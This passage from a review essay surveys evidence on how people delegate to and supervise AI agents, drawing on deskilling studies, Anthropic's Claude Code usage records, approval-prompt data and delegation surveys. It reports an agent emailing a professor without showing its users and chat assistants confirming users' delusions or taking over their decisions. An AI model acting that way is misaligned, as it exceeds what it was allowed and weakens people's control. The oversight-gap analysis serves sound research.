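How people used the AI seemed to matter again. In the second experiment, those who mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the comparison group, who never had the AI. The 37 people who had the AI but said they didn't use it solved 89%. They had practised much as the comparison group did, so their 12-point lead over that group must come from chance or from differences between the people in the two groups. Chance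 or such differences could also explain part of the gap between those who asked for answers and those who asked for hints, even though all the groups had done about equally well on three easy problems at the start.

Experiments that randomly assign the type of assistant avoid this problem. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) summarises a 2025 study of high-school mathematics by Bastani and colleagues. In that study, an ordinary ChatGPT interface raised practice grades by 48% but lowered grades on later exams without AI by 17%. A version that gave hints also raised practice grades, without the loss on exams. This is better evidence that learning depends on the form of help, and not only on who asks for it.

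An assistant may need to do more than withhold answers to help people learn. *AI Cosmos* (2026) randomly assigned 54 learners to an unrestricted assistant, one that acted as a teacher, or one with a workbench for writing, running and fixing code. The last two both withheld complete solutions, but learners with the workbench improved most. Each group had fewer than 20 people.

Learning-oriented help leaves the user with work to do, as when a booking agent gives hints about how to find a flight instead of booking one. People who delegate to save time are therefore likely to hand over whole tasks, especially when they can do so in one sentence. In a logic-puzzle experiment, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people used AI help more when it cost them less, and that those who asked for it did worse once it was no longer available.

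### Confidence and critical thinking at work

The best-known evidence on ordinary jobs is a survey by Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*. They asked 319 people who used generative AI at work at least weekly to describe tasks they had done with it. The respondents gave 936 usable examples and reported thinking critically in 59% of them. Critical thinking here included setting a clear goal, checking a claim against another source and adapting the output to its purpose.

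People reported critical thinking less often on tasks where they were more confident in the AI. Each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale was associated with roughly half the odds of reporting critical thinking. For someone with a 60% chance of reporting it, one more point would correspond to a chance of about 43%. Each extra point of confidence in their own ability was associated with about 30% higher odds. General trust in generative AI made no detectable difference once the researchers controlled for confidence on the particular task.

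The survey can't establish that confidence in AI reduces critical thinking, because at least three explanations fit:

- Confident people may see less need to check.
- People who seldom check may find few mistakes and so stay confident.
- An easy task may call for little thought and also be one the AI does well.

In the last case, thinking less may be a sensible use of effort. Of the 319 respondents, 55 said they had skipped critical thinking because a task was trivial. Another 44 cited lack of time, including a sales representative who said they could lose their job for missing a daily quota. To tell calibrated trust from overreliance, the researchers would have needed to know which outputs were wrong.

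The results also rest on people's own reports of what they did and how hard it felt. Lee and colleagues didn't test anyone's ability to think critically, and they questioned people only once. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes that such surveys don't establish that skill has declined. They can show where people say they stop checking, which helps researchers decide where to look for a decline.

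### Doctors who had worked with AI

The most cited evidence that experts lose skill comes from studies of colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. The AI in these studies marks possible growths on the video. It isn't generative and takes no actions, so a doctor who uses it delegates much less than someone who uses an agent.

In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that the 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after. This is a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

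This was an observational study, so something other than the AI may have changed between the two periods. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) collects the main criticisms. The patients differed in ways that affect how many growths there are to find, and the researchers didn't report how long doctors spent looking. The number of adenomas per examination and the detection of advanced growths also didn't fall significantly, though one might expect both to fall if the doctors had lost skill.

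A longer Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI, and counted the examinations in which they found a growth of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
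| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. However, the confidence interval for experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. These doctors found no more growths with the AI than without it, so they may never have depended on it. If so, the study was a weak test of what happens to people who do depend on AI. Among the less experienced doctors, more than a year of ordinary practice could have improved their skills enough to hide a loss.

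Pedersen and colleagues suggest another way to reconcile the two results. The Polish doctors were still using AI in some examinations when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Any loss may therefore be temporary, which would be reassuring for someone who gives up an agent for months. It would still be a problem for someone who must take over from an agent without warning.

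### Evidence from months and years

The longer studies of generative AI show gains in skill as well as losses. In a three-month experiment by Autor and colleagues, senior patent lawyers who had worked with AI did better than a comparison group on a later task without it. Junior lawyers showed no average gain, but more of them did either well or badly. The AI may have helped some juniors learn, and done the work that others would have learned from. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that workers at a call centre who had used an AI assistant handled chats faster during its outages than they had before they started using it.

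Yao followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. The records don't show who used AI, so Yao looked for likely traces of it, such as solving more problems at the first attempt and making fewer quick corrections. After ChatGPT's release, most users with stronger traces improved more slowly. Traces one standard deviation stronger were associated with a rating gain about 18 points smaller, a difference equal to 6% of the average gain.

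Among users who also reached elite contests that ban AI, the traces were not associated with significantly slower improvement. For those who had started in the AI era, a larger shift towards AI-style practice was associated with somewhat higher team scores in the university contest, a borderline result (p = 0.055). Yao interprets this as a selection effect, in which qualifying rounds without AI favour people who practise with its help and screen out those who let it do the practice for them.

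The measure may not reflect AI use, because programmers also solve more problems at the first attempt as their skills improve. Greater skill could explain the higher contest scores without any AI use, though it doesn't as easily explain the slower improvement among everyone else. The shift in practice also didn't closely match the release dates of either ChatGPT or GitHub Copilot, an earlier coding assistant.

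### Skills people can give up

Losing a skill isn't always a loss of autonomy. Many people can no longer do long division, but this does them no harm because they have calculators. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) treats delegation as harmless when the delegate is reliable and people need the displaced skill only in a few important situations. Calculators meet both conditions, and their users still decide what to calculate and can notice when an answer is a hundred times too large.

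Agents often fail to complete tasks unaided. OpenAI's coding agents, for example, completed only a quarter of one kind of task. Agents also make some decisions that a calculator leaves to its user. The comparison between agents and calculators therefore holds only for parts of a task. A traveller, for example, can safely forget how to use a fare-search site but still has to recognise that a 40-minute connection is too short.

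Shen and Tamkin suggest that programmers will have less need to remember exact syntax, because an AI query or a web search can correct mistakes. But they think programmers will still need to read code to verify it, debug to work out why it fails, and understand concepts to judge whether the design suits the purpose. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) reports that developers could understand AI-written code when it followed conventions they knew.

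People can make a judgement call only if they know there is a choice. Someone with no training in analysis wouldn't realise that "productivity" in the farm trial could mean yield per hectare or yield per unit of cost, so they couldn't ask the agent why it had picked one. The trained analysts in that trial mostly followed the agent anyway, so people need this knowledge to have control, but it doesn't guarantee control.

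People may acquire the skills worth keeping by practising the ones they want to give up. For example, if programmers learn to debug by writing code that fails, those who never write code may not learn to debug an agent's code. Mitchell and colleagues, who argue that agents push people out of the loop, propose that overseers regularly do the underlying task without AI. None of these studies tested how much unaided practice is enough, so they give employers no basis for choosing an amount, such as one day a month.

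## What usage records show about how people supervise agents

Most of the experiments on trust lasted under two hours, and participants had little to lose. Companies that run agents have records of people working on their own projects over months, which can reveal habits that a short session can't. But these records rarely show what people were thinking or whether the agent's work was right. A log of the Lisbon booking might show that the traveller approved the payment after four seconds, but not whether they had read the fare.

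Much of the public evidence comes from one company, Anthropic, and concerns Claude Code, the coding agent from the farm trial.

### Classifying sessions that nobody reads

People share private information with AI systems, and they send far too many messages for staff to read. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how Anthropic uses models to analyse conversations instead:

1. Researchers write a question, such as what task the user wants done, and a model answers it for each conversation, leaving out private details.
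2. Software groups answers with similar meanings.
3. It discards any group that comes from too few accounts or conversations.
4. A model writes a title and a short summary for each remaining group.
5. A model reads the summaries and removes groups that still reveal private information.

Researchers see the groups and their sizes, but not the conversations. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) argue in *CLIOPATRA* that these privacy layers don't protect users well enough. They extracted private details from a local copy of the system by planting conversations in it.

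In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, the system classified 94% correctly, compared with 5% for guessing. Topics are fairly easy to recognise, so this score is little guide to how accurately the system can tell who made a decision or how risky an action was, which takes more judgment.

The wording of a question also affects the results. *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a pilot in which three outside groups put their own questions to the system. The groups first tested their questions on a readable, public set of chatbot conversations. Some questions that worked there produced misleading categories when applied to real Claude conversations. Such mistakes are hard to find when nobody can read the original conversations.

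### More auto-approve and more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers late 2025 and early 2026, when Claude Code asked permission for each action unless the user changed the settings. About 20% of sessions ran on full auto-approve among people with fewer than 50 sessions, compared with more than 40% among those who had reached 750.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

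Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change in how people supervise. New users check each action before it happens, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. If that is right, a person who has turned off approval prompts may still be supervising the agent.

Some people also let the agent work for much longer without a break. Between late September 2025 and early January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, while the median stayed at around 45 seconds. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, while the number of users doubled.

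The longest turns had lengthened steadily, with no jumps when new models came out, so Anthropic doubts that better models alone explain the rise. It concludes that agents can handle more autonomy than people give them. It cites an estimate by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, that Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic warns that the two measures aren't directly comparable, because turn length measures how long the agent runs, while METR's estimate is based on how long a person would need. Also, people who closely supervise an agent on tasks it fails half the time aren't necessarily relying on it too little.

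### Other explanations for the same records

Claude Code's default setting could explain part of the rise in auto-approve. Some people may have wanted fewer prompts from the start but taken a while to change the setting. Their use of auto-approve would grow even if their trust in the agent stayed the same.

Switching to auto-approve could also increase interruptions. A user who sees a prompt can stop the agent by refusing permission, but under auto-approve they have to interrupt it. Suppose the interruption rate under each setting stays the same and only the share of auto-approve sessions rises, from 20% to 40%. For overall interruptions to rise from 5% to 9%, people would have to interrupt 21% of turns under auto-approve and only 1% with prompts (assuming equally many turns per session). A gap that large is possible, but something else probably contributed.

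Harder tasks are a plausible explanation for why experienced users interrupt the agent more. Users interrupt more on complex tasks, and experienced users may take on more of them, as Anthropic itself suggests. Comparing new and experienced users on equally difficult tasks would help to test this explanation.

The mix of users may also have changed. The analysis by experience included only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions when the study came out in February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users are unlikely to be typical. If 100 people start using an agent, 20 of them with auto-approve, and then 50 of the other 80 quit, the share using auto-approve rises from 20% to 40% even though nobody has changed their habits. Researchers could rule this out by following the same people from their first session to their 750th.

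Finally, people may have given the agent more freedom because it became more reliable, which would be a sensible response. Among Anthropic's staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

People sometimes interrupt an agent for reasons other than noticing a mistake. Anthropic had Claude identify common reasons why people interrupted it and why it stopped by itself, using a sample of 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns.

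| Why users interrupted | Share | Why the agent stopped | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| To correct it or add missing technical context | 32% | To offer a choice of approaches | 35% |
| It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% | To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| They had enough help to continue alone | 7% | To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% | To request missing passwords or access | 12% |
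| To change what they were asking for | 5% | To get approval before acting | 11% |

Impatient users add to the interruption rate just as vigilant ones do. Someone who watches closely for 40 minutes and finds nothing wrong leaves the same record as someone who has stepped away.

The records are good evidence that experienced users gave the agent more freedom but still intervened, and much weaker evidence that people had learned to monitor it well. To establish that, researchers would need to know how many serious errors the agent made and how many of those errors users caught.

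Programmers can also run code to see whether it works, which makes it easier to supervise an agent without checking each action. Anthropic expects the shift to be slower, or to look different, in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it.

It also found that, among agents other companies build on its models, 87% of actions toward simple goals had some human involvement, compared with 67% for complex goals. Both figures are upper bounds, because the model that classified the actions sometimes labeled them as having human involvement when they had none. Only 0.8% of all actions appeared irreversible, though some actions may have been simulations.

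### Questions from the agent

Claude Code also limited its own autonomy by asking questions. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest tasks, and more often than users interrupted it.

These questions can return judgement calls to the user. The agent most often stopped to offer a choice of approaches, which the agent in the farm trial rarely did. But the agent still decides which choices to raise and which options to offer, so the user may never hear about the others.

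A count of an agent's questions also leaves out the times it should have asked and didn't. The students whose agent emailed a professor without showing them the message complained that it should have asked first. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

### What a 97% approval rate means

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of approval prompts. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the figure had risen to 97% by August 2026. Both articles promote a feature in which software reviews actions instead of the user, so the company had a commercial reason to present manual approval as ineffective. Anthropic gives no sample or period for either figure, which makes the rise hard to interpret.

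Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but argues that such a high approval rate suggests many users approve them by reflex. The rate alone can't establish this. Suppose 30 of 1,000 prompts are for harmful actions. A user who rejects exactly those 30 makes no mistakes, while a user who rejects 30 at random stops only about one harmful action on average, yet both approve 97% of the prompts.

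The 97% approval rate also leaves out actions that never produced a prompt. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing certain commands to run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. Those rules may remove many routine requests, and it would be more worrying if users approved 97% of what was left. But the people who approve most casually may also be the most likely to turn prompts off, in which case the 97% would come from relatively careful users.

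When Claude presented whole plans, users rejected 39% of them. So people don't approve everything, at least when a request covers a larger piece of work. But in He and colleagues' experiment, people who only watched the booking agent trusted 87% of its plans.

Users could be reading plans and commands equally carefully even though they reject 39% of plans and 3% of commands. A plan contains more judgement calls than a single command, so users have more to disagree with. They may also routinely reject plans to revise them before work starts.

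Better evidence of careless approval comes from a test in which Anthropic replaced one prompt per session with a clearly dangerous command. The 1,053 paid testers refused it only 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which fits the approval fatigue that Mitchell and colleagues describe. In the rule for deciding when to check, d is the chance that a check catches an error, and this test estimates it directly. However, the testers weren't working on their own code, and people who are might refuse more often.

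### People choose what to build and the agent chooses how

Approvals and interruptions show when people step in, but not who makes the decisions that shape the work. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined who made those decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. It separated planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what counts as finished, from execution decisions, such as which files to change and what code to write.

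On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. This fits the case for delegation, in which people keep control of the goal and hand over the means. The agent took about eight actions per prompt when users made over 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when it made over 80% of the planning decisions.

The share of decisions a user makes doesn't show how important those decisions were. A user might choose a program's name, colours and layout while the agent chooses how to store customers' passwords. It can also be hard to say who made a decision when the agent suggests an approach and the user replies "fine". The analysts in the farm trial formally chose all their methods, but they sided with the agent in 86% of cases. A model reading the transcript could also easily miss a choice that neither the user nor the agent mentioned.

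Agents took more actions per prompt when users knew more about the task. In a typical session, a novice's prompt led to about five actions and an expert's to about 12. After Anthropic adjusted for the kind of work, its estimated value, the user's occupation, the month and the model, each of the four steps from novice to expert was associated with 9% more actions, or about 41% more in total. Much of the original gap therefore seems to reflect what experts were working on or which model they used.

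Experts also succeeded more often. By the strictest measure, which required firm evidence such as passing tests or finished code, novices' sessions succeeded 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for people with at least intermediate knowledge. When their sessions ran into trouble, novices gave up without producing any code 19% of the time, while everyone else did so 5% to 7% of the time.

This fits the evidence that people need knowledge of a task to supervise an agent doing it. But the model judged both expertise and success from the same transcript, and one sign of expertise was whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user. A session that goes well may therefore make its user look more expert. The study also can't show whether anyone later used the code or found errors in it.

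### What Anthropic's engineers said

Interviews can provide some of the reasons missing from logs. For *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025, interviewed 53 of them and analysed 200,000 internal Claude Code transcripts.

The transcripts show that employees delegated more between February and August 2025. The longest chain of actions that the agent took without human input grew from an average of 9.8 actions to 21.2. Human turns per transcript fell from 6.2 to 4.1, even though the tasks became more complex.

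The employees nevertheless described close supervision. They reported using Claude in 59% of their work on average, but more than half said they could "fully delegate" only 0–20% of it. That answer is imprecise. Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* offered 0–20% as the lowest option in the matching question about the year ahead, so people who expected to delegate nothing had to give the same answer as those who expected to delegate a fifth. Respondents may also have understood "fully delegate" differently, some as work that needs no checking and others as work that needs only a quick look.

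In the interviews, people said they handed over work that was easy to check, unimportant or boring, and usually kept high-level design for themselves. One compared their growing trust to using Google Maps, at first only on unfamiliar routes and eventually on the daily commute. This is close to Nguyen's idea of trust as an unquestioning attitude. Others tried to stay within areas they understood. A security engineer recalled that Claude had proposed something "really smart in the dangerous way", which only an experienced person would have recognised as a problem.

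Several employees worried that by relying on Claude they would lose the skills they need to supervise it. Anthropic calls this the paradox of supervision. Some employees occasionally worked without Claude to stay in practice. Others weren't concerned, because they thought they could recover the skills or would never need them again.

These people work for the company that makes the agent, and their survey answers weren't anonymous. Enthusiasts may also have been more likely to respond. The interviews are therefore better evidence of why people delegate or hold back than of how common those reasons are elsewhere. Anthropic has since begun linking survey answers to people's usage records, as its June Economic Index report describes (Anthropic, 2026). This could help show whether people supervise as closely as they say they do.

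### Conversations that could leave people less in charge

Programmers usually know what they want the code to do, but in personal matters an AI system can influence what people believe and value as well as what they do. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for this influence in 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chatbot. In these conversations, the AI mostly advises and drafts, and the user carries out the decision.

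They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments don't reflect their own values, or their actions go against those values. This definition is close to Prunkl's idea of authenticity but adds accurate beliefs. Because a chat rarely reveals someone's real values, the researchers mainly rated disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation would disempower the person. They also looked for signs that it had done so.

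| What the AI could distort | Example of severe potential | Conversations with signs that it happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Beliefs | The AI confirms a user's delusion about a government plot | 0.048% |
| Value judgments | The user trusts only the AI's ethical guidance | None found |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | 0.018% |

Severe potential for disempowerment was rare. The most common kind, which involved users' beliefs, appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). The kind involving actions appeared in about 1 in 6,000, according to BOOM's *Anthropic Paper Flags ‘Disempowerment’ Risks in Real-World AI Chats*. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those about software development.

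Rates this low are sensitive to small errors in classification. If the model had wrongly rated 1 in 2,000 harmless conversations as severe for beliefs, about two-thirds of the severe cases would be mistakes. When Sharma and colleagues compared the model's ratings with people's, over 95% were within one level of each other, but the scale had only four levels. The counts of actual harm can also miss cases, because someone who later regrets following the AI's advice may never return to say so. The researchers regard these counts as likely lower bounds.

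In a separate sample of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, for beliefs, value judgments and actions alike. Ratings were also above average when users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. They were well below average when users showed signs of having acted against their own values, but those signs often included expressions of regret, so the low ratings are unsurprising.

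People may give high ratings because they like being agreed with, or because they wanted someone else to decide and were glad of the help, so high ratings are poor evidence that a conversation left people in charge of their own decisions. Training on such ratings could also affect future models. The researchers tested a model that Anthropic trains to predict which responses people prefer. On prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, choosing the responses it scored highest did not reduce such answers or make them much more common.

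Moderate or severe potential became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers couldn't tell how much of the increase came from changes in the AI, in who leaves ratings, or in people's willingness to discuss personal problems.

### Evidence from other researchers and companies

One of the three outside groups in Anthropic's pilot has published a full study. In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) analysed 249,834 Claude.ai conversations from April and May 2026. Anthropic could review the work for privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy, but otherwise had no say in the findings.

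People led the work in 72% of conversations, and the AI worked with little or no human input in 18%. That second share was highest for making slide presentations, at 59%, and was about 5% for personal medical guidance. The data came only from a consumer chatbot, not from agents such as Claude Code. The figures probably overstate how much people would lead an agent, because chatbot users have to act on the answers themselves.

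Users were less likely to copy the AI's output unchanged when more was at stake. They did so in 21% of conversations about trivial matters and 13% of those with high stakes, such as legal or financial decisions that are hard to undo. The share of conversations in which they mainly adapted the output rose from 46% for trivial tasks to 60% for consequential ones, then fell to 52% for high-stakes ones, where more people mainly asked for explanations.

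Shao and colleagues worry that oversight may weaken where it matters most. But people facing a legal problem may ask for explanations because they don't yet know enough to revise the answer. The records don't show which is the case, and they don't include any checking or editing that people do after leaving the chat.

The classifications may be inaccurate. The researchers tested each question on ten public conversations and revised its wording until the model agreed with them on all ten. Because they used those conversations to improve the question, perfect agreement is only weak evidence of its accuracy on new ones.

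There is less independent evidence about agents. In a 2025 study cited by Anthropic, Sarkar found that experienced developers were more likely to accept code written by an agent. This resembles the rise in auto-approve, but accepting more code could reflect better instructions or better judgment as well as greater trust.

Cursor, which makes a competing coding tool, reports that its software interrupts the user at least once in about 7% of chats in automatic-review mode. Anthropic's interruption rate of about 9% is the share of turns in which the user stops the agent, so the two figures can't show which company's users supervise more closely.

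## What people say they would delegate

Usage records cover people who already have an agent, under whatever settings it came with. Surveys can also ask people who have never used one what they would want to delegate, but many respondents have to imagine the agent.

### Forty-five everyday tasks

For *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler and colleagues surveyed 289 US adults between April and July 2026, all of whom had used AI before. They wrote 45 short scenarios in nine areas of life, such as travel, personal finance and mental health, and showed each person one random scenario from each area. The main question was how much of the task people would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it. Answers ran from "none" (0) to "the entire amount" (4).

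People wanted the AI to do the whole task in 15% of cases and none of it in 16%. The average amount they would delegate was highest for travel (2.40) and communication (2.37), and lowest for mental health (1.51), where nearly a third of answers were "none". Participants also rated how much they would trust different helpers on a scale from 1 to 5, and the averages were 3.41 for human workers, 3.02 for an AI agent, and 3.43 for a person and an AI working together.

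Wheeler and colleagues then estimated how people's wish to delegate varied with each of their other answers, controlling for the remaining answers, the area of life, and their background.

| Difference between two answers | Difference in the wish to delegate (0–4 scale) |
| --- | --- |
| One point more trust in the agent | +0.47 |
| One point more willingness to let the AI lead | +0.20 |
| Has used AI for this task before | +0.16 |
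| One point more expected savings | +0.07 |
| One point more worry about losing fulfilment | −0.08 |
| One point more concern about privacy | 0.00 |

Trust had by far the strongest link to how much people said they would delegate. The model predicts a difference of about 1.9 points between someone who doesn't trust an agent with a task at all and someone who trusts it completely. That fits Lee and See's sequence, in which an attitude shapes an intention. But the survey's questions made a link very likely, because asking people how much they trust an agent to do a task is close to asking how much of the task they want it to do. People who are tired of a task may also persuade themselves to trust an agent that would take it over. The result is therefore weak evidence that making people trust an agent more would make them delegate more.

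Earlier use is a less circular predictor because it concerns something people have already done. Trying AI on a task may make people less wary of using it again, but people who were already keen to hand over a task probably also tried AI on it sooner. Expected savings are an obvious reason to delegate, but a modest one, with a difference of only 0.3 points across the whole savings scale.

### Why privacy dropped out

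The privacy result seems odd because people often name privacy as a worry about AI. Averages for six of the areas help explain the result.

| Area | Wish to delegate (0–4) | Privacy concern (1–5) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learning | 2.26 | 2.34 |
| Personal finance | 2.07 | 3.32 |
| Work | 1.96 | 3.09 |
| Physical health | 1.95 | 3.16 |
| Creative work | 1.93 | 2.46 |
| Mental health | 1.51 | 3.32 |

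People were equally worried about privacy in finance and mental health, but they wanted to delegate much more to an agent in finance. They had little concern about privacy in creative work, but still preferred to do much of it themselves.

The adjusted model compares answers within the same area, so the contrast between learning and mental health doesn't count towards the effect of privacy. It also holds trust constant. If someone trusts an agent less because it might pass on their bank details, the model counts their reluctance as an effect of low trust rather than privacy. So privacy seems to make little difference between people who trust an agent equally, but it could still matter a good deal through its effect on trust.

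It also made no detectable difference how much a task affected people's identity, their well-being or the well-being of people they cared about. This may still be consistent with the students trusting an agent less with an email to a professor than with a file search, because people can respond to high stakes by keeping the final say without doing more of the work themselves. One of Wheeler's respondents wanted an agent to arrange appointments but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment".

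Wheeler and colleagues call this bounded autonomy and describe it as a common preference, but only 8.8% of the written comments they counted explicitly asked to keep review, approval or the final decision. The share of people who want this is probably higher, because the question asked how the AI should perform the task and didn't mention approval.

### Workers' wishes and experts' views

Only five of the 45 scenarios came from the workplace category. Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) covered paid work in far more detail in *Future of Work with AI Agents*. Between January and May 2025, they had 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations rate a total of 844 computer-based tasks from their own jobs. They asked the workers to think about job security and enjoyment before answering.

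Workers rated how much they wanted tasks automated on a five-point scale, and the average rating was above the midpoint for 46% of the tasks. The most common reason for wanting automation, given in 69% of favourable answers, was to free up time for more valuable work. But most averages were close to the midpoint, with only 7% of tasks scoring 4 or more and 6% scoring 2 or less, so a small change in mood or wording could move many tasks across it.

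Shao and colleagues also had 52 AI experts rate the tasks, and both groups used a scale of human involvement:

| Level | Part played by the person |
| --- | --- |
| H1 | None: the agent does the task alone |
| H2 | Minimal input, for the best results |
| H3 | Equal partner: the two do better together than either alone |
| H4 | Input without which the agent can't complete the task |
| H5 | Continuous involvement |

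Workers chose a higher level of human involvement than the experts for 47.5% of tasks, the same level for 26.9%, and a lower level for about a quarter. Equal partnership was the most common choice among workers in 47 of the 104 occupations. The experts thought agents could already do most of the tasks alone in 16 occupations, including computer programmers and travel agents.

The researchers conclude that workers want more human involvement than is technically necessary, and they expect friction as agents improve. The wording of their survey makes this conclusion doubtful, because they asked workers how much collaboration with an AI system they would *need* to complete the task effectively, not how much they would like. Some of the gap between workers' and experts' ratings may therefore be a disagreement about what AI can do, between workers who know the task better and experts who know the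 technology better. The experts also agreed only moderately with one another (0.51 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). Their ratings date from early 2025, and agents have improved a great deal since then.

The question about automation avoids this problem because workers were told to suppose the AI could do the whole task. Their answers correlated only weakly with the experts' ratings of what AI could do (0.17). Many of the tasks that agents could take over were ones workers didn't particularly want to lose.

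### Tasks people want to keep

In both studies, people were more reluctant to delegate something they valued doing. Shao and colleagues found a correlation of −0.28 between enjoying a task and wanting an agent to do it, slightly stronger than the correlation between fear of losing a job and wanting an agent (−0.22). In arts, design and media, workers favoured automating only 17% of tasks. Several said they would gladly hand over the tedious parts of the job, but not the work of creating the content.

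Wheeler and colleagues asked how worried people would be that life would become less exciting or fulfilling if an AI could do the task. This worry has a small effect. The model predicts that extremely worried people want the AI to do about 0.3 points less than people with no such worry. Unlike the other objections, though, it doesn't weaken as agents improve. A better agent makes fewer mistakes, which gives people less reason to distrust it, but someone who likes cooking still has the same reason to cook. In the rule for deciding when to check, this reason is the term v, the value of taking part, which doesn't change as p rises.

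The surveys collected only predictions, and people don't always know in advance what they would miss. A traveller might delegate planning a holiday and then find that the planning was much of the pleasure. Someone else might keep doing their own accounts out of pride when they would be happier delegating them.

### Three-quarters, two-fifths or one in fourteen

Polls of the general public differ widely on how willing people are to let an agent spend their money. *Australians wary of personal AI agents, survey finds* (Laguilles, 2026) reports an October survey of 1,442 Australian adults by the market research firm Conjointly. Half would not let an agent do any of ten everyday tasks without checking with them first. A quarter would let it add items to a shopping list and 19% would let it negotiate a lower bill, but only 8% would let it book flights or holidays and 7% would let it make a purchase.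 When Conjointly put the same questions to 1,385 Americans, 40% ruled out all ten tasks.

Adobe (2025), which sells AI tools, surveyed 1,011 Australians and found that 42% were comfortable with an AI assistant completing a purchase or booking that matched their preferences. In June 2026, the consultancy Accenture announced that 74% of consumers would rather trust their own AI agent than their best friend to buy something for them. The figure comes from *Talk to my AI agent* (Wright, Oteh and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 25,590 people in 16 countries.

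Putting the questions side by side removes much of the conflict.

| What people said yes to | Share | Survey |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trusting an agent more than a best friend to make a purchase | 74% | Accenture |
| An agent carrying out specific instructions, such as a return | 74% | Accenture |
| An assistant completing a purchase "that matches my preferences" | 42% | Adobe |
| An agent choosing what to buy, with the person approving it | 32% | Accenture |
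| An agent buying by itself within set limits | 9% | Accenture |
| An agent making a purchase without approval | 7% | Conjointly |

Accenture and Conjointly got nearly the same result when they asked a similar question. The 74% figure comes from a different question, which compared trust in an agent with trust in a best friend. Someone can trust an agent more than their best friend to buy a washing machine without trusting either with their payment card. The result also depends on who the agent is compared with, since a best friend may know nothing about washing machines. Wheeler's respondents rated human workers higher than agents.

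Adobe's wording didn't mention approval, so some people may have assumed they would confirm the order before it was placed. It also described a purchase that would match their preferences, though a cautious buyer would want to check that.

The best-friend figure was reported less precisely as it spread. *Are we finally starting to trust agents?* (Hale, 2026) put it under a headline that didn't mention purchases, which made it seem that 74% of people trust an agent more than their best friend in general. In September, Sean Mitchell's *Gen Z trust AI more than friends for buying advice* (2026) described it as trust in AI "when deciding what to buy", which is closer to taking advice than to letting an agent act.

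Accenture advises companies on selling through AI agents, and it urges brands in its report to move quickly. That interest isn't evidence that it invented any results, and it published the 9% figure too. But Accenture chose which numbers to put first, and the 9% figure would have given brands little reason to hurry.

It also found that consumers were more than twice as likely to trust an agent owned by a brand or retailer as one from an AI company. Their main reasons were that the retailer knew what they liked, gave good service and had a large selection. These are reasons to think the agent is competent, but they are little evidence of whose interests it serves, which Manzini and colleagues think users should also ask about. A retailer has an obvious motive to make its agent favour its own products.

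### Who answers

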